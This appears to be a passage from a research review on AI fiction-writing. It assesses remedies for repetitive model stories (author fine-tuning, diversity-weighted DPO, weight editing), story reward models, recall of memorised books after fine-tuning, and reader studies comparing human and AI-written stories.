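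The writers and raters were not experts either, so the higher marks for AI stories are weak evidence of literary quality. Book sales are also only a rough guide to quality. *Bits In, Bits Out* describes a study of Amazon data which found that, judging by numbers of ratings, the average book became worse after 2022, the top 1,000 in each category improved somewhat and the top 100 stayed the same. This is consistent with AI helping people produce more books without improving the best ones, though the study couldn't determine which authors had used AI or how.

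### How much of the gap the remedies close

Raising the temperature restores some variety in models that haven't had preference training, but does little for the assistants people use. Verbalized sampling removes most repetition of names and recovers about two-thirds of a base model's variety in creative writing. The share of human variety it recovers may be lower, because base models may themselves be less varied than people. Giving one old model a different person's plan for each story closes about half of the gap with human writers, on a measure that combines plot and wording.

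These partial successes are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the similarity of a model's stories is fixed, because the stories became more varied without any change to the model's weights. They also show that an assistant's default story is a poor guide to the range of what it can write. But no remedy tested so far has made a model's plots as varied as those of a population of writers, and much of the variety produced by the most effective remedy comes from people.

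Most people will keep typing a short request and reading the first answer. A remedy will help them only if a company builds it into the product, for instance by having the software pick one of several plans at random and keep a record of what other users have received. Each story would cost more, but the company wouldn't need a new model.

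## Whether further training can produce better and more original fiction

If a little extra training made an assistant write as well as a skilled novelist, its usual bland prose would come from how companies train assistants, not from a limit set in pretraining. Training on a single author's books has come closest to that standard, at least for short imitations. It is harder to establish whether training can make stories more original or varied, partly because most methods for doing so need a judge that can recognise a good unusual story.

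### Training on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading MFA programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 noted authors, such as Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie or Han Kang. Writers and models received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of that style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. In the summary of one Ernaux passage, a girl comes home from Mass, her parents quarrel over lunch, and her father drags her mother through the family café.

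The researchers then tried author fine-tuning for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's text. They left the passages used in the contest out of the training data.

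The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the excerpts, though no writer judged their own work. None of them knew which excerpts came from a model. To judge quality, they read one human and one model excerpt and chose the better written. To judge style, they also read the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. They made 10,920 judgments in all.

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the model's excerpt 60 times in 100, the odds of choosing it are 60/40, or 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human one are 40/60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, which is 2.25. In general, if p is the share of choices that go to the model, the ratio is

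[p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio above 1 means the model was chosen more often. The table gives each odds ratio with the model's matching share of choices in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | After author fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
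| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Experts chose the human excerpt for quality only about 2.8 times as often as the prompted model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but those figures are odds ratios. The figures of 82.7 and 62 percent that Chakrabarty and Dhillon give for the same kind of comparison are further from an even split, possibly because they are based on the majority verdict of the three experts who read each pair.

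After fine-tuning, the experts clearly preferred the model for capturing an author's style, but only slightly preferred it for quality. The odds ratio for quality has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the model 52 to 63 percent of the time. General readers, who tend to look for clarity and flow, already preferred the prompted models for quality, and they preferred the fine-tuned ones by a wider margin.

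Part of the improvement came from using fewer clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI writing did worse with the experts, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of that effect. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. But even before fine-tuning, clichés and two other measures of style together accounted for only about a quarter of the effect, so most of it remains unexplained.

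### What a short imitation can show

Fine-tuning a model on an author's work still trains it to predict the next token. Experts usually rejected GPT-4o's prose before this fine-tuning and slightly preferred it to trained writers' prose afterward, so changing the training text was enough to improve it. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction doesn't prevent a model from writing good sentences. It also supports Lambert's view that assistants write blandly because companies train them for other things.

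However, the two conditions differ in more than the training. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones all came from GPT-4o and covered 30. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the conditions author by author, the model's share of quality choices rose for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13.4 percentage points. These comparisons pool all readers, and only nine of the 72 quality judgments on each author's fine-tuned excerpt came from experts, so the results mostly reflect general readers.

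Across authors, the gain from the extra training had almost no correlation with the amount of training text. Tony Tulathimutte had only two usable books, while Haruki Murakami had 22. Two books may be enough to learn a style. Or the model may already have learned to write this way in pretraining, and the extra training may mainly have steered it back to that kind of prose.

Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a book. No one in the experiment judged anything longer than 450 words, so it provides no evidence that a fine-tuned model could sustain a plot or keep its characters consistent over a novel.

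The experiment didn't test originality of plot either. Ernaux had already decided that the girl would come home from Mass and that the quarrel would start over lunch, and the summary included both events. A model could do very well at this task without inventing anything for a character to do. In earlier comparisons with human fiction, models fell short largely in choosing what characters do.

The human writers were at a disadvantage too. They had to suppress their own voices and imitate another author. The fine-tuned model was trained on every available book by that author, while the writers had only 20 excerpts, although they could take as long as they liked. An expert reader might prefer the model's imitation of Ernaux to a young novelist's imitation but still prefer that novelist's own work to both. The model also had help from the team, which used GPT-4o to correct grammar and logical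 slips in the fine-tuned excerpts and generated a new excerpt if the first one left out part of the summary or copied the original.

The study can't show whether 20 stories from the Ernaux model would resemble each other more than 20 by Ernaux, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt. A company could build 1,000 such models for roughly $81,000 and pick one at random for each request. This would surely give readers a wider range of styles, but it might not give them a wider range of plots. If all 1,000 models kept the assistant's habits of invention, readers would still get the same kinds of stories, such as the one about the lighthouse keeper, in different styles.

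### When the good sentences belong to someone else

A model trained on an author's books might write well because it has memorised good passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their excerpts for copying and found little overlap in wording with the originals. But in 2026 two of them worked on a study that found this kind of training can lead models to reproduce long passages from published books, including books that were not in the extra training data.

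In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, much as in the author experiment. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books and sampled 100 answers to each summary. Their main measure is the share of a book's words that appear in any of those answers as part of a matching run of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the summary. Before the extra training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7 percent of a book by this measure, and its longest matching run was 26 words.

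After the models had trained only on Murakami's novels, their average recall of books by other authors was 49 percent. Recall reached 85 to 90 percent for some books, and the longest single run of recalled text exceeded 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but training on machine-written stories produced very little recall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra training restores the models' recall of text they had memorised during pretraining.

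The percentages are less alarming than they sound, because about 77 percent of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, and each passage of a book had 100 chances to match. Only 5.6 percent of the matching words were in runs of more than 50 words, or roughly 3 percent of the average book. That share was much higher for popular books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

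A model can also recall a passage other than the one summarised, as happened in about 40 percent of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words. In the most striking case, summaries of 23 parts of Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all produced the same passage. Comparing a new story only with the scene it was meant to imitate could therefore miss copying from elsewhere. A model that repeats a memorised passage in answer to 23 requests also has a problem with variety as well as originality.

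These results don't show that the excerpts in the reader experiment were copied. Readers in that experiment saw one answer per author, already checked for overlap, whereas these results pool the matches from 100 answers. But a check for matching words can't detect an image or a turn of thought that the model took from a book and reworded. A fair test of originality would have to cover those too.

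In the same study, post-training mostly hid memorised text without erasing it. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced as much as 92 percent of a book, with one unbroken run of 2,680 words. The post-trained assistant version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, but after training on Murakami the range rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. A base model's range of plots could also survive post-training and be recoverable, though remembering a book word for word is a different ability from inventing many kinds of story.

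### Giving unusual stories more weight

Author fine-tuning changes the examples a model learns from. Another approach keeps preference training but changes what it rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys several methods of this kind. Chung and colleagues (2025) reweight the training objective in favour of unusual answers. DivPO (2025) chooses training examples to keep answers that are good but rare. Creative Preference Optimization rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

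DPO shows how reweighting can work. For a pair of stories in which raters preferred w to l, let p₀ be a story's probability before training and p its probability now. A version of DPO with a weight d for unusual stories gives the pair the penalty

−d × log σ(β log [p(w) / p₀(w)] − β log [p(l) / p₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The expression inside σ measures how far training has raised the preferred story's probability relative to the rejected one's. The larger it is, the smaller the penalty. If d is 1 for every pair, this is ordinary DPO. To favour variety, the developer makes d larger when the preferred story differs more from other answers to the same prompt.

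In this example, a model starts out equally likely to write about a lighthouse keeper or a tax inspector. Raters compare the two stories 100 times and choose the keeper 60 times. Each comparison the keeper wins has a weight of 1, and the developer chooses a weight, w, for each comparison the inspector wins. Training therefore pulls the model towards the keeper with a total weight of 60 and towards the inspector with a total weight of 40w. The total penalty is lowest when the keeper has gained on the inspector by a factor of exp(r/β), where r = ln(60/(40w)). The table shows the keeper's share of the stories when the penalty is lowest.

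| Weight when the inspector wins | Keeper's share, β = 0.1 | Keeper's share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 98% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 43% |

A weight of 1.5 exactly cancels the majority's preference and leaves the two stories equally likely. With a small β, a weight of 2 makes nearly every story about a tax inspector, and inspectors would soon become as overused as keepers had been. The developer would have to keep measuring which stories had become common and adjust the weights.

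The method counts only the preferred story's unusualness, so a bizarre story that raters reject gets no help from being bizarre. A plain novelty bonus lacks this safeguard and has to rely on a separate quality score. What a story has to differ from also matters, because a bonus for differing from published fiction could push every answer towards the same strange plot, just as banning common names led models to overuse new ones.

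A program also has to measure how different a story is, and it might give a high weight to a familiar plot in a new setting. These methods can make better use of readers' occasional preference for unusual stories, but if raters never prefer one, there is nothing to give extra weight to.

### Editing a model without training it

A method from 2026 changes a model's weights without any training examples or ratings. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, run a model on two sets of short instructions, one meant to bring out creative behaviour and the other its opposite. The shortest set contrasts instructions such as "Surprise me" with "Be precise". The method then estimates how much each weight contributes to the model's processing of each set. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which multiplies the input xⱼ, the estimate is

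Sᵢⱼ = Σ |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖

where the sum runs over all tokens in the instructions and ‖xⱼ‖ is the size of the input. The method selects weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others, and multiplies them by 1 + α, where α sets the strength of the edit. All other weights stay as they were.

Schapiro and colleagues tested this on six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to name ten words as unrelated as possible. The edited models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores, compared with the 88th for models given only a creative prompt. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used this same task to pick the best settings for each model.

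They then kept those settings and tested the models on two other tasks, suggesting uses for everyday objects and designing challenges for a game show, with 720 people rating the answers. Edited models scored higher on originality in both, by 0.36 and 0.40 standard deviations on average, but their suggested uses were rated less practical. The best-rated suggestion, which was unusual but would be hard to carry out, was to hollow out a book's pages, glue in strips of wood and play it as a marimba.

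Variety improved mainly at the level of single words. In the word task, the unedited models' ten most frequent words made up a quarter of all the words they produced, and the edit cut this to about 15 percent. The similarity between a model's own answers fell by only 2.4 percent for object uses and 5.5 percent for game-show challenges. The edit also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about three percentage points. An attempt to spare the weights important for that test lowered accuracy slightly further.

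Nobody in the study wrote or judged a story. Some of the instructions used to find the weights concern storytelling, such as a request for an opening line that makes the reader question reality, but that doesn't show that the edited models would tell better or more varied stories. A story's strange ideas need to fit together, and the drop in practicality suggests the edit could make this harder. The results do show that the edit can bring out some variety in a finished assistant without new examples, at least in short answers.

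### Finding a judge for stories

Any method that trains on preferences at a large scale needs a program to do most of the judging. Ordinary reward models, the obvious choice, do this poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a test made up of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from fiction and poetry to advertisements. The researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text got a 2, and a 3 also required originality.

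Four ordinary reward models, which read a text and output a score, picked the annotators' choice 52.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One was built for mathematics, so its failure is unsurprising. Two have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like an error in the published table. Even so, none of the four exceeded 63 percent in either language.

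Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, but only one of the three tested reached the headline figure of 81.8 percent, and only in English. It scored 73.3 percent in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50 and 63 percent across both languages. General assistants averaged 53.9 percent as judges, and those with step-by-step reasoning did no better than the rest, so reasoning alone can't explain the best model's success. Differences in text length might have helped it, because the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, even though Ying and colleagues had tried to remove pairs of very different lengths.

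In two other tests, models trained specifically on stories judged them more reliably. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts. In each pair, one story had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later. The best reward model picked that story in 78 percent of new pairs, compared with 73 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best assistant they tried. Training a model to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy to 72 percent.

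*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder format in which the judge must pick the preferred story out of four. The paper's own reward model chose correctly 75 percent of the time.

| Test | Source of the preferences | Chance | Existing models | Best model trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | Trained annotators | 50% | 42–82% | Not tested |
| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | 50% | 58–73% | 78% |
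| StoryAlign | Language models, checked by people | 25% | 15–66% | 75% |

A reward model can do well on such a test and still be a poor guide for training. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories their reward model ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4 percent of the time. The reward model may have learned what Reddit users like about each other's stories, which is little help in judging a chatbot's. Or the 64 stories may have been so alike that people had little reason to prefer one over another.

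It did no better with experts' judgments. On pairs from the 2023 test with New Yorker stories, it was right 47 percent of the time, slightly below chance. It was also close to chance on three of four other writing tests. Training a model to score well on it might earn more upvotes on Reddit without bringing the model's fiction any closer to the quality of New Yorker stories.

The reward model in *StoryAlign* was more useful for choosing among a model's own stories. When it and rival reward models each picked one of 16 stories by a Llama model, people ranked its choice higher in 68 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the rival, and lower in 14 to 26 percent. It also correctly rated human stories above models' stories far more often than most existing judges, which tended to rate the models' stories higher. Training a model with those judges would move its fiction further from what people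 write.

This remedy may have its own bias. In about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs, the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a model's altered version. In the part of the test that includes human stories, the human one is always the right answer. A judge could therefore score well by recognising signs of human authorship, regardless of the story's quality. Xia and colleagues used only 20 samples to check the assumption that people prefer the human originals.

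### Would a better judge reward originality?

A judge that predicted readers' preferences perfectly would reward originality only as much as readers do. There is some evidence that readers do reward it. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* gave their top mark for originality, so a judge that predicted their scores would have to recognise something like it.

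But a reader's surprise depends on what that reader has seen before. In one of the winning Reddit stories, a singer draws back velvet curtains and performs to thunderous applause, and the ending reveals that she is only singing in the shower. A rater who meets this ending once may enjoy it. A model rewarded for it could reuse it in half its stories, and the reward model would keep giving them high scores because it scores each story alone. R1's showy phrases may have become frequent in the same way.

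Even a perfect judge of single stories would have this problem, so a judge for fiction would need access to the model's other stories. It could then lower the reward for the shower ending each time it appeared, as the weight in the DPO example does for common plots, so that even the thousandth reader could get something new.

Human judges would need the same information, which a single pair of stories doesn't provide. Experts who read 20 stories from one source could judge how original each one was compared with the rest and grade the set as a whole. Developers could train a reward model on those grades, though collecting them would be much slower and more expensive than collecting choices between two short excerpts.

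### The experiment still missing

Each result so far covers only part of the question. Author fine-tuning improved quality in short passages with ready-made plots, CreativityNeuro made lists and game-show ideas less repetitive, and the story judges rank individual works. The missing experiment would train one base model in different ways and test quality, originality and variety on the same full-length stories.

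One version of the model would go through ordinary assistant training. Another would learn from short stories by hundreds of authors, so that it couldn't succeed by imitating any one of them. A third would learn from the same stories and then go through preference training that gave extra weight to good, unusual plots. Each version would write 20 stories of several thousand words for each of 100 new premises, and 20 people would write stories from the same premises in their own voices.

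Expert readers who had no part in the training would judge the stories blind, some one at a time and others in sets of 20 from a single source. The researchers would check the stories against published fiction for borrowed plots and images as well as matching words. The human stories would be the main expense. At the $75 that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for a 450-word passage, 2,000 passages would cost $150,000, and stories ten times as long would cost far more.

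If the version trained on published stories matched the human writers on quality but kept returning to the same plots, better examples would have fixed the prose but not the lack of variety. If giving extra weight to unusual plots then closed the gap in variety without lowering the experts' marks, companies would have a way to improve both quality and variety. If it didn't, the researchers could repeat the preference training with people choosing the stories instead of a reward model. An improvement would mean the reward model was at fault. If the plots were still alike, the researchers could examine the base model next.

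## What readers, experts and automatic measures are judging

Training can only be as good as the judges that score the stories, and judges disagree about whether models write better fiction than people. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers show different texts to different people and ask different questions.

### Why the verdicts conflict

*The Reader is the Metric* lists six comparisons of human and machine writing whose results seem to contradict each other:

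| Human writers | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average writers | Average readers | Model ahead |
| Leading poets | Average readers | Model ahead |
| Writing students | Writing students | About even |
| Average writers | A language model | About even |
| Professional writers | Literary experts | People ahead (two studies) |

The models lost only when experts compared them with professionals. None of the six studies had experts compare them with average writers, so the studies' results together can't separate the effect of the judges from that of the competition. General readers preferred the model even to leading poets, which suggests that the judges matter, though this result covers only poetry. The author fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because experts and general readers judged the same excerpts and disagreed about the prompted models.

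The paper's explanation is that readers give different weights to the same qualities. In its simplest form, a reader's score for a text is

U = Σ w_f x_f

where x_f is how much of quality f the text has and w_f is how much the reader cares about it. Suppose a model's story gets 8 out of 10 for ease of reading and 4 for the development of its theme, while a person's story gets 5 and 8. A reader who gives ease a weight of 0.7 and theme a weight of 0.3 scores the model's story 6.8 and the person's 5.9. If another reader has the opposite weights, the scores are 5.2 and 7.1. The two readers could agree about every quality of both stories and still choose different winners.

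To estimate real readers' priorities, the researchers measured 17 features of 1,471 stories, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and swings in emotion. For each of 101 readers, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader preferred, then recorded which features it relied on. The program could combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. The readers fell into two groups. One, which included most of the non-experts, cared about readability and rich language. The other, which included most of the experts, cared about theme, rhetorical variety and how the emotions developed.

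However, the stories came from five collections, and each had only one kind of reader, such as business students or critics. The critics and business students therefore read different stories, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. The 17 features also leave out references to other works. In the longer stories Russell and colleagues studied, human authors used such references about twice as often as models.

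### Six stories and 1,682 readers

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg (2026) tested general readers. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader whether a person or an AI had written the story, but for some readers this was false. The readers then rated the story's quality and how engaging and absorbing they found it. This account of the design comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

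ChatGPT's stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026). Their ratings rose another 3 percent when readers believed a person had written the stories.

About 280 people read each story, so the average rating for any one story should be fairly precise. But any conclusion about ChatGPT's fiction in general, or about people's, rests on only three stories. Six stories can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if authorship made no difference to quality, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that ChatGPT wrote the three best, no matter how many people read them.

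A small difference in averages is easier still to produce by chance. Suppose readers rate stories from 1 to 7 and the human stories average 4.5, so that 6 percent is 0.27 points. If stories by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of three has a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.41

A gap of 0.27 would then be unsurprising. The 0.5 is invented, but real stories could easily differ that much, and a different set of three human stories might have reversed the result.

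Appel, Malecki and colleagues used far more stories and fewer readers. They randomly assigned each of 380 people to read one story from a set of 100 by humans and 100 by AI. Readers found the two groups equally novel and entertaining but the AI stories less absorbing, the opposite of Sears and Weisberg's result. With about two readers per story, the ratings of individual stories mean little, but the comparison between the groups covers a much wider range of fiction, which makes this the better design for testing general claims about how readers respond to AI stories.

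Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 other people two stories on the same theme and asked which one a person had written. Readers were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. The 52 percent result is consistent with guessing, but 40 percent is too low. If about 450 people took part in each experiment, guessing would produce a score that low far less than once in 10,000 attempts. Readers in that experiment must have noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps because they assumed a person had written the one they preferred. People with more experience with AI tended to guess better, but people more familiar with fiction did not.

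The paper attributes ChatGPT's higher ratings to its stories being easier to read. This fits what Russell and colleagues found in longer stories, where models usually followed a single plot and explained the theme, leaving readers less to work out. Researchers could test this explanation by editing a human story so that the narrator explains the ending, then checking whether its ratings rise. If they did, part of the models' advantage would come from explaining the story, which experts often dislike. That part would also have little to do with originality, because clear narration can make any plot, new or old, easier to follow.

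### What a label changes

Readers' opinions of a story also depend on who they think wrote it. An experiment reported in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) found that an AI label lowered ratings whether or not the label was true. University of Michigan research from January 2026 found that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they learned that AI had helped produce it, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). The university's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted when the researchers tried to reduce it in their experiments.

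Bias against AI writing may affect readers' ratings more than their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but the label made no difference to how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to read the rest. Some readers may use a low rating to express disapproval of AI while still wanting to know how the story ends.

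In the Sears and Weisberg study, the label affected quality scores less than the text did. Suppose a human story labelled as AI scores 100. If the effects add up, the same story would score 103 when correctly labelled. A ChatGPT story would score 106 when correctly labelled and 109 when labelled as human. ChatGPT would therefore still score higher for quality if every reader knew who wrote each story. Three stories from each source are too few to show that this holds generally, but a bias of this size wouldn't hide a large difference in quality.

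Removing the labels doesn't fully remove the bias, because readers can still guess the source. An expert who has read hundreds of chatbot stories may recognise one from its first paragraph and mark it down for that reason. In the author fine-tuning experiment, experts gave low ratings to recognisably machine-written excerpts, which could reflect this bias, a dislike of the prose, or both. Asking judges to guess the source after each rating would help a little in separating these explanations. If they rated human stories lower when they mistook them for AI, suspicion could be the cause, but weak human stories might also be more likely to be mistaken for AI.

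Il Foglio calls it an "aesthetic prejudice" to believe that an author's biography makes a story more valuable. Chiang would disagree, since he thinks part of a work's value comes from who made it and under what circumstances. Readers who agree with him can reasonably rate a story lower after learning its source. But their ratings then measure something outside the text, so researchers can't use them to tell whether models write worse stories.

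### Pleasant at first, hollow afterwards

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that general readers who like AI fiction and the many people who describe it as empty are both correct. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims for mass appeal, such as a sentimental song or an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet. Klinge and colleagues take three criteria for it from the philosopher Tomas Kulka.

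Kitsch appeals to stock emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as love or nostalgia. It presents its subject competently and in a familiar style, so people recognise the subject at once, but it adds little to what they already feel about it. A souvenir magnet from Paris works because it reminds its owner of a happy week there, and it would mean nothing to someone with no connection to the city. People tend to like what they can process easily, so they can enjoy kitsch more than a demanding work that has more to offer.

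Klinge and colleagues then connect each criterion to how models work. Training on next-token prediction rewards frequent continuations, which they say leads to conventional style and common emotions. RLHF rewards answers that people like, which leads to mass appeal. They also argue that because a model draws its words from a set of probabilities, it has no artistic intention and nothing of its own to communicate. They conclude that current training almost necessarily produces kitsch, and they find it hard to imagine training that would avoid it.

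To see whether readers notice, they chose ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from only that premise. In a pilot study, 60 people chose the kitschier story in each pair without knowing who had written it. They picked the model's story 50.7 percent of the time. This near-even split may not mean that the stories were equally kitschy, because the participants' written definitions of "kitsch" fell into four different groups.

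In the main study, 101 new participants first chose one of those four definitions. For each of five pairs of stories, they then said which story was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The last two columns of the table show estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between story pairs.

| Meaning of "kitsch" | People | Model's story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the model's story more, if the human story seemed kitschier | The same, if the model's story seemed kitschier |
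|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85% | 50% | 64% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 71% | 52% | 80% |
| Bad art | 22 | 32% | 91% | 29% |
| Quirky or special taste | 27 | 42% | 64% | 72% |

People who chose one of the first two definitions, which match the academic ones, found the model's story kitschier about 80 percent of the time. The other 49 participants did so about 38 percent of the time. Readers enjoyed the model's story more in 67 percent of all comparisons, with no significant difference between the four groups. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like these stories because they are kitschy. But those who defined kitsch as easy reading could have judged a story kitschier because they enjoyed it, since a story that someone enjoys may feel easier to read.

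The premises could also have made the model's stories more sentimental. In one of the human originals, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench, and the reader gradually learns that he was once drunk in a playground, screaming for a child he had lost. GPT-4o's premise for this story begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair". The model wrote about a man in a dark room with a bottle of whiskey and a stuffed lion, who decides to honour the dead child by changing himself. Tom's story reveals its emotion through events, but the premise made that emotion part of the assignment. A human writer given the same premise might have produced something sentimental too. Also, all ten model-written stories came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

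The experiment shows that many readers find these stories more emotional and easier to read than prize-winning human ones, and often enjoy them more. Its evidence about the cause is much weaker, and each part of the argument from training has a possible reply. A model that had learned the frequencies in its training text perfectly would write conventional stories only as often as people do. Developers could ask expert readers to supply the preferences for RLHF, and training GPT-4o on individual authors' books was enough to make experts slightly prefer its excerpts. But no experiment with readers could refute the point about intention. If a work without an artist's intention is kitsch by definition, a model's story would be kitsch even if every critic thought it was a masterpiece.

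Klinge and colleagues also applied their argument to science, expecting research produced entirely by language models to be conventional and calling incremental research the scientific equivalent of kitsch. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with its unfamiliar central construction, is a clear counterexample. The training Klinge and colleagues describe evidently doesn't make all of a model's work conventional, though the proof doesn't show that models can avoid kitsch in fiction.

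### Average people and the best writers

A model can be more creative than the average person but far less creative than a good writer, so a study's result depends on which of them it uses as the standard. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made both comparisons in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), using a word-association test in which 100,000 people had named ten words as unrelated as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and computes the average distance between their embeddings over all 21 pairs:

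score = (100 / 21) × Σ d(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

"Cat" and "dog" lower the score because they are close in meaning, while "cat" and "thimble" raise it. Some models scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model.

These two results are compatible. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better half's average is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average. A model 0.5 standard deviations above the overall average would outscore 69 percent of people and still fall below the better half's average.

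The second result may already be out of date. On a bell curve, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean is roughly the 79th percentile. The small models that Schapiro and colleagues tested reached the 88th percentile on the same kind of test with only a creative prompt. The two studies may have used different comparison groups, but the higher-scoring half of people probably no longer beats every model at naming unrelated words.

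A list of words has no plot, and its score doesn't reflect whether the model gave a similar list before. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues therefore also compared haikus, film synopses and very short stories. Models came close to human writing but remained behind highly creative people. The researchers again used automatic measures, including how widely the meaning ranges within a text. A story that jumped between unrelated subjects could score well on that measure even if it made no sense, so these results are only indirect evidence about the quality of fiction.

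An average can also hide the effect of selection, which matters in literature because editors publish only a few of the stories they receive. In an invented example, people's stories average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a model's average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows the expected mark of the best story an editor would find if the marks followed a bell curve.

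| Stories read from each source | Best human story | Best model story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

The model would usually win a comparison of one random story from each source, but people would win a comparison of the best of 50 from each, and both results would be correct. General readers who rate unselected stories and experts who read the New Yorker could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they had the same taste.

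Ismayilzada and colleagues compared several kinds of judge on the same task in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). They had 60 models and 60 people write five-sentence stories that included a few given words. On automatic measures, the models' language was complex, but their stories scored lower than the average person's for novelty, surprise and variety. Experts' ratings broadly agreed with those measures, but non-experts and language-model judges rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones.

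This is good evidence that the choice of judge can reverse the result, since all the judges rated stories from the same task. The models also fell short of the average person on novelty, so the gap isn't always limited to the very best writers. But five sentences leave almost no room for a plot to develop, and complex language may impress a non-expert more in a text that short than it would over twenty pages.

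### Counting new sequences of words

Many automatic measures define novelty as the use of word sequences that don't appear in a large collection of earlier text. Suppose a story contains this sentence: "The old keeper climbed the stairs and lit the lamp with his brother's letter." The earlier texts contain "the old keeper climbed the stairs" and, somewhere else, "and lit the lamp". If a match must be at least five words long, only the first six of the sentence's 14 words count as old, so the sentence scores 57 percent novel. If four-word matches count too, only the last four words are new, and the score falls to 29 percent.

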